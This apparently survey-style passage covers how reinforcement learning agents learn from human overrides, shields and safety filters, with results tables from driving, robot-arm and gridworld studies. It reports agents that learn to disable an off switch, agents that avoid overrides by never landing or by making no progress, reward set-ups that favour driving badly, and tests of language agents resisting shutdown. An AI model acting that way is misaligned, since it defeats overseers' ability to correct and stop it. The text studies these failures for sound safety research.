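*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses two gridworlds to show that ignoring overrides has its own drawback. In the first, the agent must pass through a corridor where, half the time, an override holds it in place until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the override. In the second, the agent is heading for gold worth 50 and can drink some whisky on the way for an extra 5. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold. We want an agent that avoids both the button and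 the whisky.

None of Langlois and Everitt's four algorithms managed this in slightly altered versions of the two grids. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch working but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. (Some virtual Sarsa runs wavered at the off switch, which Langlois and Everitt put down to unstable training.)

The off switch and the whisky affect learning in the same way, because both make the executed action differ from the one the agent chose. Q-learning values each state as if the agent's best action will be carried out there. It therefore values the corridor as if nothing will stop the agent from reaching the goal, and the drunk state as if the agent will walk straight to the gold with 5 points already earned. An algorithm that accounts for the whisky's effect on the agent's actions also accounts for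 the effect of the off switch.

The designers can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing what counts as an override. They record the executed action when the off switch changes what the agent does, as before, but record the proposed action when the whisky does. Stumbling then becomes part of the environment, so Q-learning can learn that a drunk agent that chooses "right" often ends up somewhere else, and avoid the whisky. Crediting the proposed action at the cliff edge likewise made the overseer part of the environment.

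On a real robot, a worn motor should count as part of the environment and a human takeover as an override, so the log has to record which of them changed the agent's action. The method also requires that the change depend only on what the agent proposes in the current state, so it can't handle the overseer in Simulation-Oversight, whose decision depends on what the agent would do in other states.

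Leike and colleagues' original experiments, which used small neural networks, showed the same pattern. Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, ignored the off switch only after the researchers changed the code to update on the executed action. It drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update didn't. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button.

### Taking the shield away

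If Q-learning ignores overrides, we might expect an agent trained behind a shield to do well without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this with deep Q-learning on a two-player version of Snake. The shield looks several moves ahead and blocks turns that are too likely to end in a collision. One agent trained without a shield, and another trained behind a shield that gave no feedback about blocked actions. Two more received a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

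| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---:|---:|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one during training, but did worse once the shield was removed. Without feedback, the agent failed to learn the safety constraint. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Q-learning, because the theorem requires the agent to try every action, and the agent never gets to try the actions the shield blocks.

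Penalties recovered less than half of the lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the constraint is harder to learn from penalties because they apply to moves that might lead to a crash some time later, whereas the unshielded agent learns from the move that causes the crash. They conclude that a shield used in training should stay on afterwards. The four agents were nearly equal with the shield on.

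### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs apply to agents that keep a table with a separate estimate for every state and action. If the agent never tries an action, its estimate in the table stays at the starting value. A neural network instead extrapolates the estimate from other actions, and may set it far too high.

This matters for actor-critic methods, which engineers often use for robots. One network, the critic, estimates $Q$, and another, the actor, learns to propose actions that the critic rates highly. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a problem with training the critic on executed actions. Whenever the filter changes a proposed action, the actor relies on the critic's estimate for the proposed action, but the critic never trained on it.

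Crediting the proposed action causes a different problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 1 metre per second. Proposals of 2, 5 and 20 metres per second all become 1 and get the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 2 was closest to the limit. Adding a penalty proportional to the size of the correction gives the three proposals different rewards.

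Markgraf and colleagues also compared making the filter part of the environment with making it part of the policy. When it is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the filter's effect from experience. When it is part of the policy, the training signal passes through the filter, which removes any information about how far the proposal was beyond the limit. Aliasing did more harm when the filter was in the policy, although with suitable penalties this arrangement could match or beat putting it in the environment. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a similar loss of information when a filter switches to a fixed fallback action, because the executed action then no longer depends on the agent's policy.

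An agent trained with a safety filter can perform very badly without it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots to reach their goals without colliding. A standard actor-critic agent trained with a filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the value of unsafe actions it proposed and to a lack of near-collision states in the training data.

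Their remedy deals with both causes. The critic learns only from executed actions and never has to rate an action outside the data during training. They fill in the missing states with artificial near-collisions, so no robot has to get into danger, then compute the filter's action in each and train the policy to copy it. In simulation, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

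Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a robot that sets its velocity directly can cross its safety margin when it copies the filter imperfectly. If the robot starts out safe and never exceeds the filter's limit on its approach speed by more than $\nu$, it can cross the margin by at most $\nu/\alpha$, however long it runs. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and an excess of 0.1 metres per second, the most it can cross is 20 cm. So an agent can learn to do without its filter, but the filter has to supply the right action in states that it normally keeps the agent out of.

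The effect on large language models is much less clear. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting the wrong folder, the overseer blocks the command, and the agent goes on to finish the task. If the only reward is for finishing, a simple policy-gradient update makes the blocked command more likely too. This is the cliff-edge case in which the proposed action gets the credit. To prevent this, the designers would have to exclude the blocked command from the update or penalise it.

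Langlois and Everitt's propositions don't cover policy gradients. In a small extra experiment, they tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with an overseer that tended to run the actions the agent was least likely to choose. REINFORCE settled on a different policy from all the other algorithms and earned slightly less than Q-learning. They left the explanation to future work.

Tests on finished language models can't settle the question either. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert a shutdown request partway through a recorded conversation and see whether the agent stops, postpones the shutdown, refuses, or asks to verify the request. This can reveal that an agent resists its overseer, but to find out whether overrides during training caused the resistance, researchers would need to compare the agent with a similar model trained without overrides.

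## What can an agent learn from being overridden?

Designers can also train an agent deliberately on its overrides, and their methods differ mainly in which part of the episode they use. Suppose a self-driving car travels down a street for ten steps. It keeps to its lane on steps 1 to 5, then steers right, towards a parked van, on steps 6 and 7. At step 8 the driver takes the wheel and steers left, then hands control back after step 9.

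| What the designers do | Steps 1–5 (no override) | Steps 6–7 (just before it) | Steps 8–9 (driver in control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the corrections | Ignore | Ignore | Copy "left" |
| Copy everything, with weights | Copy, low weight | Copy, low weight | Copy "left", high weight |
| Model when people step in | Treat silence as approval | Treat silence as approval | Copy "left" and learn what prompted it |
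| Penalise overrides | Reward 0 | Reward 0, then −1 | Reward 0 |
| Label the value of actions | Pass value back from later steps | Pass value back from later steps | "Left" is worth 1 and "right" −1 |
| Compare actions in predicted states | Ignore | Ignore | Copy "left" and prefer it to "right", here and further ahead |

### Copying the correction

Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger"), from 2018, uses only the steps on which the human had control. In this episode, it trains the policy to reduce

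$$-\log \pi(a_8 \mid s_8) - \log \pi(a_9 \mid s_9),$$

where $a_8$ and $a_9$ are the driver's actions. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 20% at step 8, that step adds 1.6 to the loss, and at 80% it adds only 0.2. The car learns to steer away from a van that is already close. It learns nothing from the good driving on steps 1 to 5, and nothing tells it that turning right at step 6 was a mistake.

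Weighted regression, the method in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, trains on all ten steps but gives more weight to the driver's steps. This preserves the good driving, but the car also weakly copies the turn towards the van.

### Learning from silence

A driver who doesn't take over has also revealed something. MILE, the 2025 method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, uses its model of when people step in to learn from this. Let $\pi_h$ be the driver's own policy, $\hat\pi$ what the driver expects the car to do, and $c$ the effort of taking over. The model says that

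$$P(\text{override} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[\log \pi_h(a \mid s) - \log \pi_h(a' \mid s)] - c\big)\Big].$$

The difference of logarithms measures how much better the driver's action seems than the expected one, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability.

Suppose that near the van the driver would steer left 98% of the time and right 2% of the time, and that $c = 2$. The model gives a 95% chance of an override if the driver expects the car to steer right, and a 2% chance if the driver expects it to steer left. Silence is therefore about 20 times as likely when the driver expects the car to steer left. On an empty road where the driver would happily go either way, the chance of an override is 2% whatever the driver expects, so silence reveals nothing about that expectation.

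Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together. One is the car's policy, which stands in for $\pi_h$, and the other represents $\hat\pi$. Half of the loss measures how well the networks predict whether an override happens at each step, and the other half is HG-DAgger's loss on the corrections. Only the policy is needed after training.

In simulation, MILE matched or beat five other methods on four tasks, but the simulated humans stepped in according to the same model that MILE assumes. A test on a real robot arm is more convincing. The arm used camera images to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, and a person supervised it for three runs per round. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. In a separate study with ten people, MILE's model predicted their overrides better than a neural network trained directly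 on earlier rounds.

The model uses only the current state, so it counts the lack of an override on steps 6 and 7 as approval, even if the driver was just slow to react. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, and they propose a different rule, in which an override is likely if the value of the robot's situation has risen by less than some amount over the last $k$ steps, and unlikely otherwise. When simulated people followed this rule, six learning algorithms ranked in the same order as they did with real people. Two other models of the overseer matched the real ranking less closely.

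### A penalty for each override

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue for learning from the decision to take over, since people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, for instance, has noticed the danger but sets a poor example to copy. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the step before each override and 0 to every other step. It needs no other reward.

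In the driving episode, step 7 gets the −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for step 6 moves towards −0.9 and the estimate for step 5 towards −0.81, although the car did nothing wrong at step 5. Other drives correct the estimate for step 5. When the car goes straight on at step 6 and nobody takes over, the agent learns that the trouble started after step 5. It can then learn to stay away from the van, which it could not learn by copying the driver's two steps.

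Luo and colleagues tested the method with simulated overseers that acted badly but could judge well. When a separate value estimate was higher for the overseer's action than for the agent's by more than a margin $\delta$, the overseer stepped in, usually with a probability of 95%. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF, well-timed overrides | RLIF, random overrides | HG-DAgger |
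|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-legged walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Turning a pen by hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The agent far outperformed its overseer when overrides were well timed. Timing them at random removed much of the benefit, and results also worsened as the overseer's estimate of value became less accurate.

Their main theorem makes a similar point. If the overseer's own policy is $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ and the policy behind its judgement is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the learned policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

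$$\min\{V^{*}-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\; V^{*}-V^{\pi_{\text{exp}}}\} + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with those two. A good judge is enough, even one who drives badly. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and disagreement on 20% of steps, the last term is $20\delta$, so the guarantee soon becomes useless if the overseer tolerates large mistakes.

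With a real person supervising a robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance. It reached 100% success after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and 95% on cloth unfolding after seven rounds. Overseers who step in too readily are a problem for this method because they penalise harmless actions. Xue, An and Yan suspect that people do this near danger zones in simulated driving (*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*).

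### Putting a value on the takeover

RLIF ignores the fact that the driver chose "left" in particular. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), a 2022 method for simulated driving, raises the estimated value of the driver's actions and lowers the value of the ones the driver overrode. Its successor, proxy value propagation, gives both a fixed target. At each overridden step, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, minimise

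$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2,$$

where $a_h$ is the driver's action and $a_n$ is the action the agent proposed. At every step, they also apply the Q-learning update with the reward left out, so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. This second part spreads the labels to steps on which nobody took over.

If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the driver is in control, because the driver is then doing the right thing, the agent can get the most reward by driving so badly that the driver never lets go. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that a policy trained this way learned nothing useful, however much the human helped.

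Their own method seems to have a weaker version of the problem. The best action at step 8 is worth 1, so the update for step 7 raises the value of steering towards the van to 0.9. Passing values back still did far more good than harm, because without it, success in simulated driving fell from 86% to 22%. One likely reason is that on other drives the driver takes over a step earlier and labels that same turn −1.

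Peng and colleagues compared four methods with a real person at the keyboard in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. They then tested the agents on new roads without the person.

| Method | Steps with the human in control | Success alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 of 51,000 | 5% |
| Weighted regression | 35,800 of 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 of 40,000 | 14% |
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 of 40,000 | 86% |

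The older methods had fewer runs, so their figures are less certain. The gap was smaller in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the new method succeeded 73% of the time and weighted regression 60%.

In CARLA, half of every training batch came from human-controlled steps, and without this rule success fell from 73% to 33%. The agent also acted without random noise, because drivers found a jittery car tiring and hard to correct. With a random policy, success was 20%.

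In MetaDrive, the supervised agent crashed about 77 times during training, compared with about 1,740 times for an ordinary reinforcement learner. The supervised agent had fewer crashes in total because it needed much less training than the ordinary learner, which trained for a million steps. The two crashed at nearly the same rate per step.

### Corrections for states that never happened

If the driver hadn't taken over at step 8, the car would have got closer to the van at steps 9 and 10. The agent most needs to learn about these states, but the override kept them out of the data. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills them in with predictions. About once a second, a program predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if the agent keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the screen. The driver takes over if the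 path leads to danger.

Cai and colleagues then assume that the driver would prefer the same correction in the first $L$ predicted states. For each of these states $\tilde s$, and for the state in which the driver took over, they add the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss shrinks as the policy comes to favour the driver's action over its own. They also copy the driver's actions, as HG-DAgger does.

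The assumption becomes less reliable further ahead. Steering left is correct at step 8, but braking may be better when the car is almost touching the van. A larger $L$ covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less reliable, and the error bound contains one term for each effect. In MetaDrive, $L = 4$ worked best.

After 10,000 steps with a real driver, the agent succeeded on 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation. The driver was in control for 29% of the steps instead of 49%. With a programmed expert instead of a real driver, success fell from 81% to 42% without the preference loss, and to 4% without copying. All these tests took place in simulators, and the method assumes that the driver always knows and performs the right correction.

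### The lander that never lands

RLIF assumes that an agent nobody overrides is doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a counterexample. In the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to touch down gently on a landing pad. A simulated overseer stopped the run whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained only to avoid overrides never landed. They stayed away from the ground, so the overseer had no reason to stop them.

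The same thing could happen to the car. Imagine that every drive ends in one of three ways: the car passes the van, waits behind it forever or hits it. We can draw each policy as a point in a triangle whose corners are "always passes", "always waits" and "always hits". If the overseer prevents only collisions, the policies that need no overrides form the edge between "always passes" and "always waits". Every point on this edge is equally good at avoiding overrides, including the "always waits" corner.

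Pronovost and colleagues generalise the triangle by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The set of all achievable $d$ is a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the overseer overrides action $a$ in state $s$, the expected override rate is

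$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

This is linear in $d$, so it reaches its minimum on a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. An agent that learns only to avoid overrides can end up anywhere on that face. An action can take the agent off the face even if nobody overrides it, because it may lead to a state where an override is unavoidable. The robot's step onto the ice beside the pit was one such action.

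They call overrides informative if all the policies on the face do the task about equally well, meaning that the largest difference in task reward between any two of them is small. If passing the van is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, that difference is 1. If the overseer also takes over when the car waits too long, only the "always passes" corner is left, so the difference is 0.

This conflicts with the aim of interfering as little as possible. An agent learns the most from overrides when the overseer stops every action that differs from the best policy's, and very little about the task when the overseer stops only one disastrous action. A shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues describe, which forbids only what could endanger safety, may give excellent protection but help the agent learn little about the task.

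### Staying close to an earlier policy

Something has to choose a point on the face. RLIF uses a learning algorithm that also favours randomness, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when this preference is weak, the algorithm behaves as if every policy on the face had a task reward of zero. It simply picks the most random one. Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$, which may have learned from demonstrations, and maximises

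$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

The second term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and $\omega$ is a small weight.

For a single decision, the solution multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{-\phi/\omega}$ and rescales. Suppose the old policy passes the van 60% of the time, waits 30% and hits it 10%, and the overseer always prevents collisions. With $\omega = 0.1$, the probability of hitting the van falls to nearly zero, and the car passes 67% of the time and waits 33%. The most random policy on the face would give 50% each. But if the old policy had waited 60% of the time and passed 30%, RIFT would make the car wait 67% of the time.

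RIFT guarantees that the best policy for this objective has an expected override rate no higher than that of $\pi_0$, and strictly lower unless $\pi_0$ was already on the face. This is because the new policy scores at least as well as $\pi_0$ on the whole objective. It can't do better on the second term, since nothing is closer to $\pi_0$ than $\pi_0$ itself, so any gain must come from fewer overrides. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it doesn't ensure that the agent gets better at the task. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that, if the face contains more than one behaviour, no way of choosing among them is best for every possible task.

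What an agent learns from an override depends partly on how the update handles the end of a run. In the Twizy, the update set the value of everything after a takeover to zero. RIFT also ends the run at an override, but its update still includes the estimated value of the next state. When Pronovost and colleagues tried the Twizy's method without penalizing overrides, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success at landing collapsed.

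Experiments compared RIFT with RLIF on Lunar Lander and two simulated walking or running robots. The overseer stepped in when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. RLIF did well when the threshold was strict, but RIFT kept improving the policy as the threshold became looser. The Lunar Lander experiments also included late or unreliable overseers.

| Overseer | Landings with RLIF | Landings with RIFT |
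|---|---:|---:|
| Steps in immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Raises a false alarm in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
| Raises a false alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

Misses do less damage than false alarms here because a missed override only weakens the signal, while a false alarm ends the run and hides what would have followed. RIFT could also go beyond its starting point. When the overseer objected even to an expert's landing speed, the craft learned to descend more slowly and to circle round for a second attempt.

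For RIFT to help, the starting policy has to contain useful information about the task. In one test, that policy had learned only from overrides and landed about half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLIF because overrides in these experiments were emergency stops, which gave it none of the corrective actions it can normally add to its data. The overseers were all programs, and training on Lunar Lander took 2.5 million steps, far more than the 10,000 to 51,000 steps in the driving experiments that people supervised. Nobody could watch a robot for that long, so RIFT still needs to be tested with human overseers.

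### Corrections on real robots

Recent work on real robots tends to combine corrections with practice and a task reward. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A two-armed robot runs a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempts a task many times. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes, much as in HG-DAgger. Afterwards, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.

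A second model uses these attempts to learn to predict how many steps remain in the task. If an action leaves the robot closer to finishing than expected, by more than a set margin, it is labelled "positive", and otherwise "negative". The robot's policy then trains on all the data, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot is working, this input is always "positive", so the robot favours the kinds of action that made progress.

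In the driving episode, steps 6 and 7 would probably get a negative label, because steering towards a van delays the journey. Steps 8 and 9 would get a positive label whatever the prediction, since Amin and colleagues always label corrections as positive. But they don't expect corrections to be enough, because taking over disrupts the task, experts vary in quality, and it is hard to make a robot faster by correcting it. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried.

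On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These gains come from the corrections, the unassisted attempts and the success labels together, so we can't tell from them how much the overrides contributed.

Researchers disagree about whether every correction should get a positive label. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) gives every correction a positive label for a humanoid robot in a shop. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections to humanoids as mixed in quality because their complicated bodies are hard to control remotely, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reassigns credit for the poor stretches of successful runs that contain overrides. In *OHP-RL*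 (2026), corrections guide each policy update directly instead of serving as examples.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found human corrections worse than full demonstrations, and they use the corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the reward on every step the human controls. The bonus alone would create the trap that Peng and colleagues found. With a bonus of 0.5 at step 8 and a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary learning would add 0.45 to the value of steering towards the van at step 7.

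Keeping two estimates of value prevents a bonus at one step from affecting the value of earlier steps. The first estimate uses only the task reward. The second, which trains the policy, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first estimate. In simulation, performance was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, whereas with a single estimate large bonuses caused training to fail.

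On three tasks with a real robot arm and one human overseer, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a pretrained model on two tasks for two-armed robots, and compared it with reinforcement learning that also copies the corrections. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the other method. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the other method, though this second comparison is too small to establish much by itself.

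### When fewer overrides mean a better agent

Most of these methods should make overrides rarer as the agent learns. But the rate can also fall because the overseer steps in less readily, or because the agent avoids overrides by making no progress instead of driving well.

Suppose a car meets the parked van on 100 drives. At first it steers towards the van on 10 of them, and the driver takes over each time. Later there are only 2 overrides. (These numbers are invented.)

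| What changed | Overrides | Drives finished with the driver | Drives the car would finish alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| The car learned to pass the van | 2 | 100 | 98 |
| The car learned to stop behind it on 30 drives | 2 | 70 | 68 |
| The driver stopped paying attention | 2 | 92 | 90 |

The last three rows have the same override rate but differ in the final column. Measuring the values in that column requires letting the car drive without help, which should be done in a simulator when measuring collisions.

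A fall in the override rate is good evidence that the agent is improving if the overseer's standard and the mix of situations stay the same and the agent still finishes its tasks. Luo and colleagues' pen-turning task met these conditions. The simulated overseer used a fixed rule, and overrides became rarer as the success rate rose. A fixed rule isn't enough by itself, since the lander that never landed also had an overseer that followed one.

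Comparing override rates between methods can be misleading too. In Peng and colleagues' CARLA tests, the version without balanced training batches needed 2,800 human-controlled steps to the full method's 6,600, but succeeded less than half as often. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the driver controlled 29% of steps with their method and 32% with an older method, ThriftyDAgger, but the agents later succeeded 76% and 45% of the time, respectively.

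The human's override rate can also fall because another overseer has taken over some of the work. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested an automatic intervention agent on five tasks with a real robot arm. Compared with HIL-SERL, an earlier method that adds human corrections to the data for reinforcement learning, the agent reduced human-controlled steps by 57% and raised average success by 8.6%. Both *UniIntervene* and its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), count only the steps that a human controls, so a robot can have a low human override rate while still depending on frequent help from a program.

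## Who should call for the override: the human, the agent or a second model?

A person can notice when an override is needed, or the agent can ask for help. Designers can also require the person and the agent to agree, or train a second model to decide as the person would. The choice determines who has to pay attention and which failures get through.

| Who decides | Who has to pay attention | Failures likely to get through |
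|---|---|---|
| The human | The human, at every step | Ones the human notices too late |
| The agent | The agent, with a human on call | Ones the agent doesn't expect |
| Both must agree | Both | Ones that either overlooks |
| A second model | The model, after a human has trained it | Ones unlike its training examples |

### Watching three robots at once

Researchers call an arrangement human-gated if the person decides when to take over, as in HG-DAgger, and agent-gated if the agent decides when to hand over control. A person can catch mistakes that the agent fails to detect, but only by watching constantly. People also react late, and they may become more or less strict as they get used to the agent.

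In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had ten people each supervise three simulated robots at once. Each robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. With HG-DAgger, the participants did nothing but watch the robots and take over when they thought it necessary. With three agent-gated methods, the robots asked for help, and the participants played a card-matching game between requests.

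| Method | Takeovers | Rings threaded | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | (no game) |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who watched full time got no more done than people who played cards until a LazyDAgger robot called for help. The full-time watchers also reported more frustration and mental effort, probably because three robots are hard to follow at once. But letting the agent decide when to call for help doesn't by itself improve results. SafeDAgger's robots called for help about twice as often as people chose to step in, and they threaded the fewest rings.

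### What makes an agent ask

An agent-gated method needs a warning score that it can compute without the human. For SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict whether a car's steering would differ from a reference driver's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the network predicted a larger difference, the reference driver took over. In a racing simulator, with a program as the reference driver, a car that had learned only from recorded driving drove without fault under this arrangement. The reference driver was in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

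However, disagreement is a poor measure of danger. Hoque and colleagues point out that a robot arm can stray far from the human's path in empty space without doing harm, but a small error matters when the arm is gripping something. ThriftyDAgger therefore uses two other scores, novelty and risk.

To measure novelty, they train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the human's data. The copies tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so the variance of their proposed actions is the novelty score.

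Risk covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment when the ring has to go over the peg. It equals $1 - Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. Because of the discounting, risk is more useful for ranking states than as a literal probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 63%.

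The robot asks for help if either score passes its threshold. After training with both scores, it threaded the ring by itself in 73 of 100 attempts. Dropping either score from training reduced that to 49.

The thresholds come from a budget, the share of steps on which the robot may ask for help. Suppose the budget is 1% and the robot has visited 10,000 states. The method sets the novelty threshold so that only 100 of those states score higher, and does the same for risk. Either score can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, nearly twice the nominal 1% in total. Unlike the threshold in the cost rule, these thresholds don't depend on whether a request is worth making.

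The budget also limits the number of requests rather than the human's working time. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the human takes each time. Once a ThriftyDAgger robot has help, it keeps the human until its risk is below the median and its own proposals are close to the human's actions. In training, this led to 0.88 takeovers and 44 human actions per successful episode, compared with 1.49 takeovers and 20 actions for HG-DAgger. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is easier on the human only if each switch costs as much time as about 38 actions.

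### Agents that keep asking

An agent with a fixed uncertainty threshold may keep asking for help it no longer needs. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* gives an example from simulated driving in MetaDrive. At one bend, a proficient agent steered correctly and the expert saw no need to step in, but the variance across copies of the agent's policy was still above the threshold. Copies can disagree about exactly how to take a bend even if all of them would take it safely. A threshold set from a budget, such as one that triggers a request in the least familiar 1% of states, has a similar problem, because even a perfect agent has a least familiar 1%.

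The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead learns a score from the human's corrections. In each state where the human has acted, it trains the score of the human's action towards −1. If the agent's current action still differs from the human's by more than a set amount, AIM trains that action's score towards +1. As in Peng and colleagues' proxy value propagation, a second update spreads these values to earlier steps, so the agent can request help before it makes the mistake. As the agent learns to match the human, AIM trains fewer of the agent's actions towards +1, and the scores fall.

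AIM and ThriftyDAgger each had up to 2,000 steps of expert control in two simulated tasks.

| Task and method | Steps with the expert in control | All training steps | Success alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving, ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Driving, AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
| Grid with doors, ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 7,400 | 42% |
| Grid with doors, AIM | 400 | 4,400 | 63% |

On the grid, AIM used a fifth as much of the expert's time. In driving, it used about the same amount but produced a much better agent. The expert controlled a slightly larger share of all driving steps with AIM (24%) than with ThriftyDAgger (21%), although AIM's rate was lower during the first 4,000 steps. AIM's threshold is also a quantile, set at the top 5% of scores for past states, so the rule alone doesn't guarantee that requests will stop. The experts were neural networks, so these tests don't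 show that AIM saves effort for a person.

A fixed threshold isn't always a problem. Zhang and Cho kept SafeDAgger's threshold at 0.05 throughout, and the reference driver's share of the driving still fell from round to round. They retrained the predictor after each round, so its predictions kept up with the car's improvement. The most important requirement is that the score measure the agent's current mistakes.

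### One request per task

An agent that can ask for help only once or twice has to choose the moment well. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a small language model doing household tasks described in text, such as finding an object that someone may have moved. At any step, the small model can ask a stronger one to choose the next action.

Asking for help whenever the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold worked worse than asking at random moments. With about one request per task, the agent succeeded 42.5% of the time using the threshold, compared with 47.5% when it asked at random. The threshold rule did badly because the stronger model would take one good step, then the agent would take control, get into difficulty again and trigger another request.

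Min and colleagues instead put a price $r$ on each request. Roughly speaking, the agent asks if

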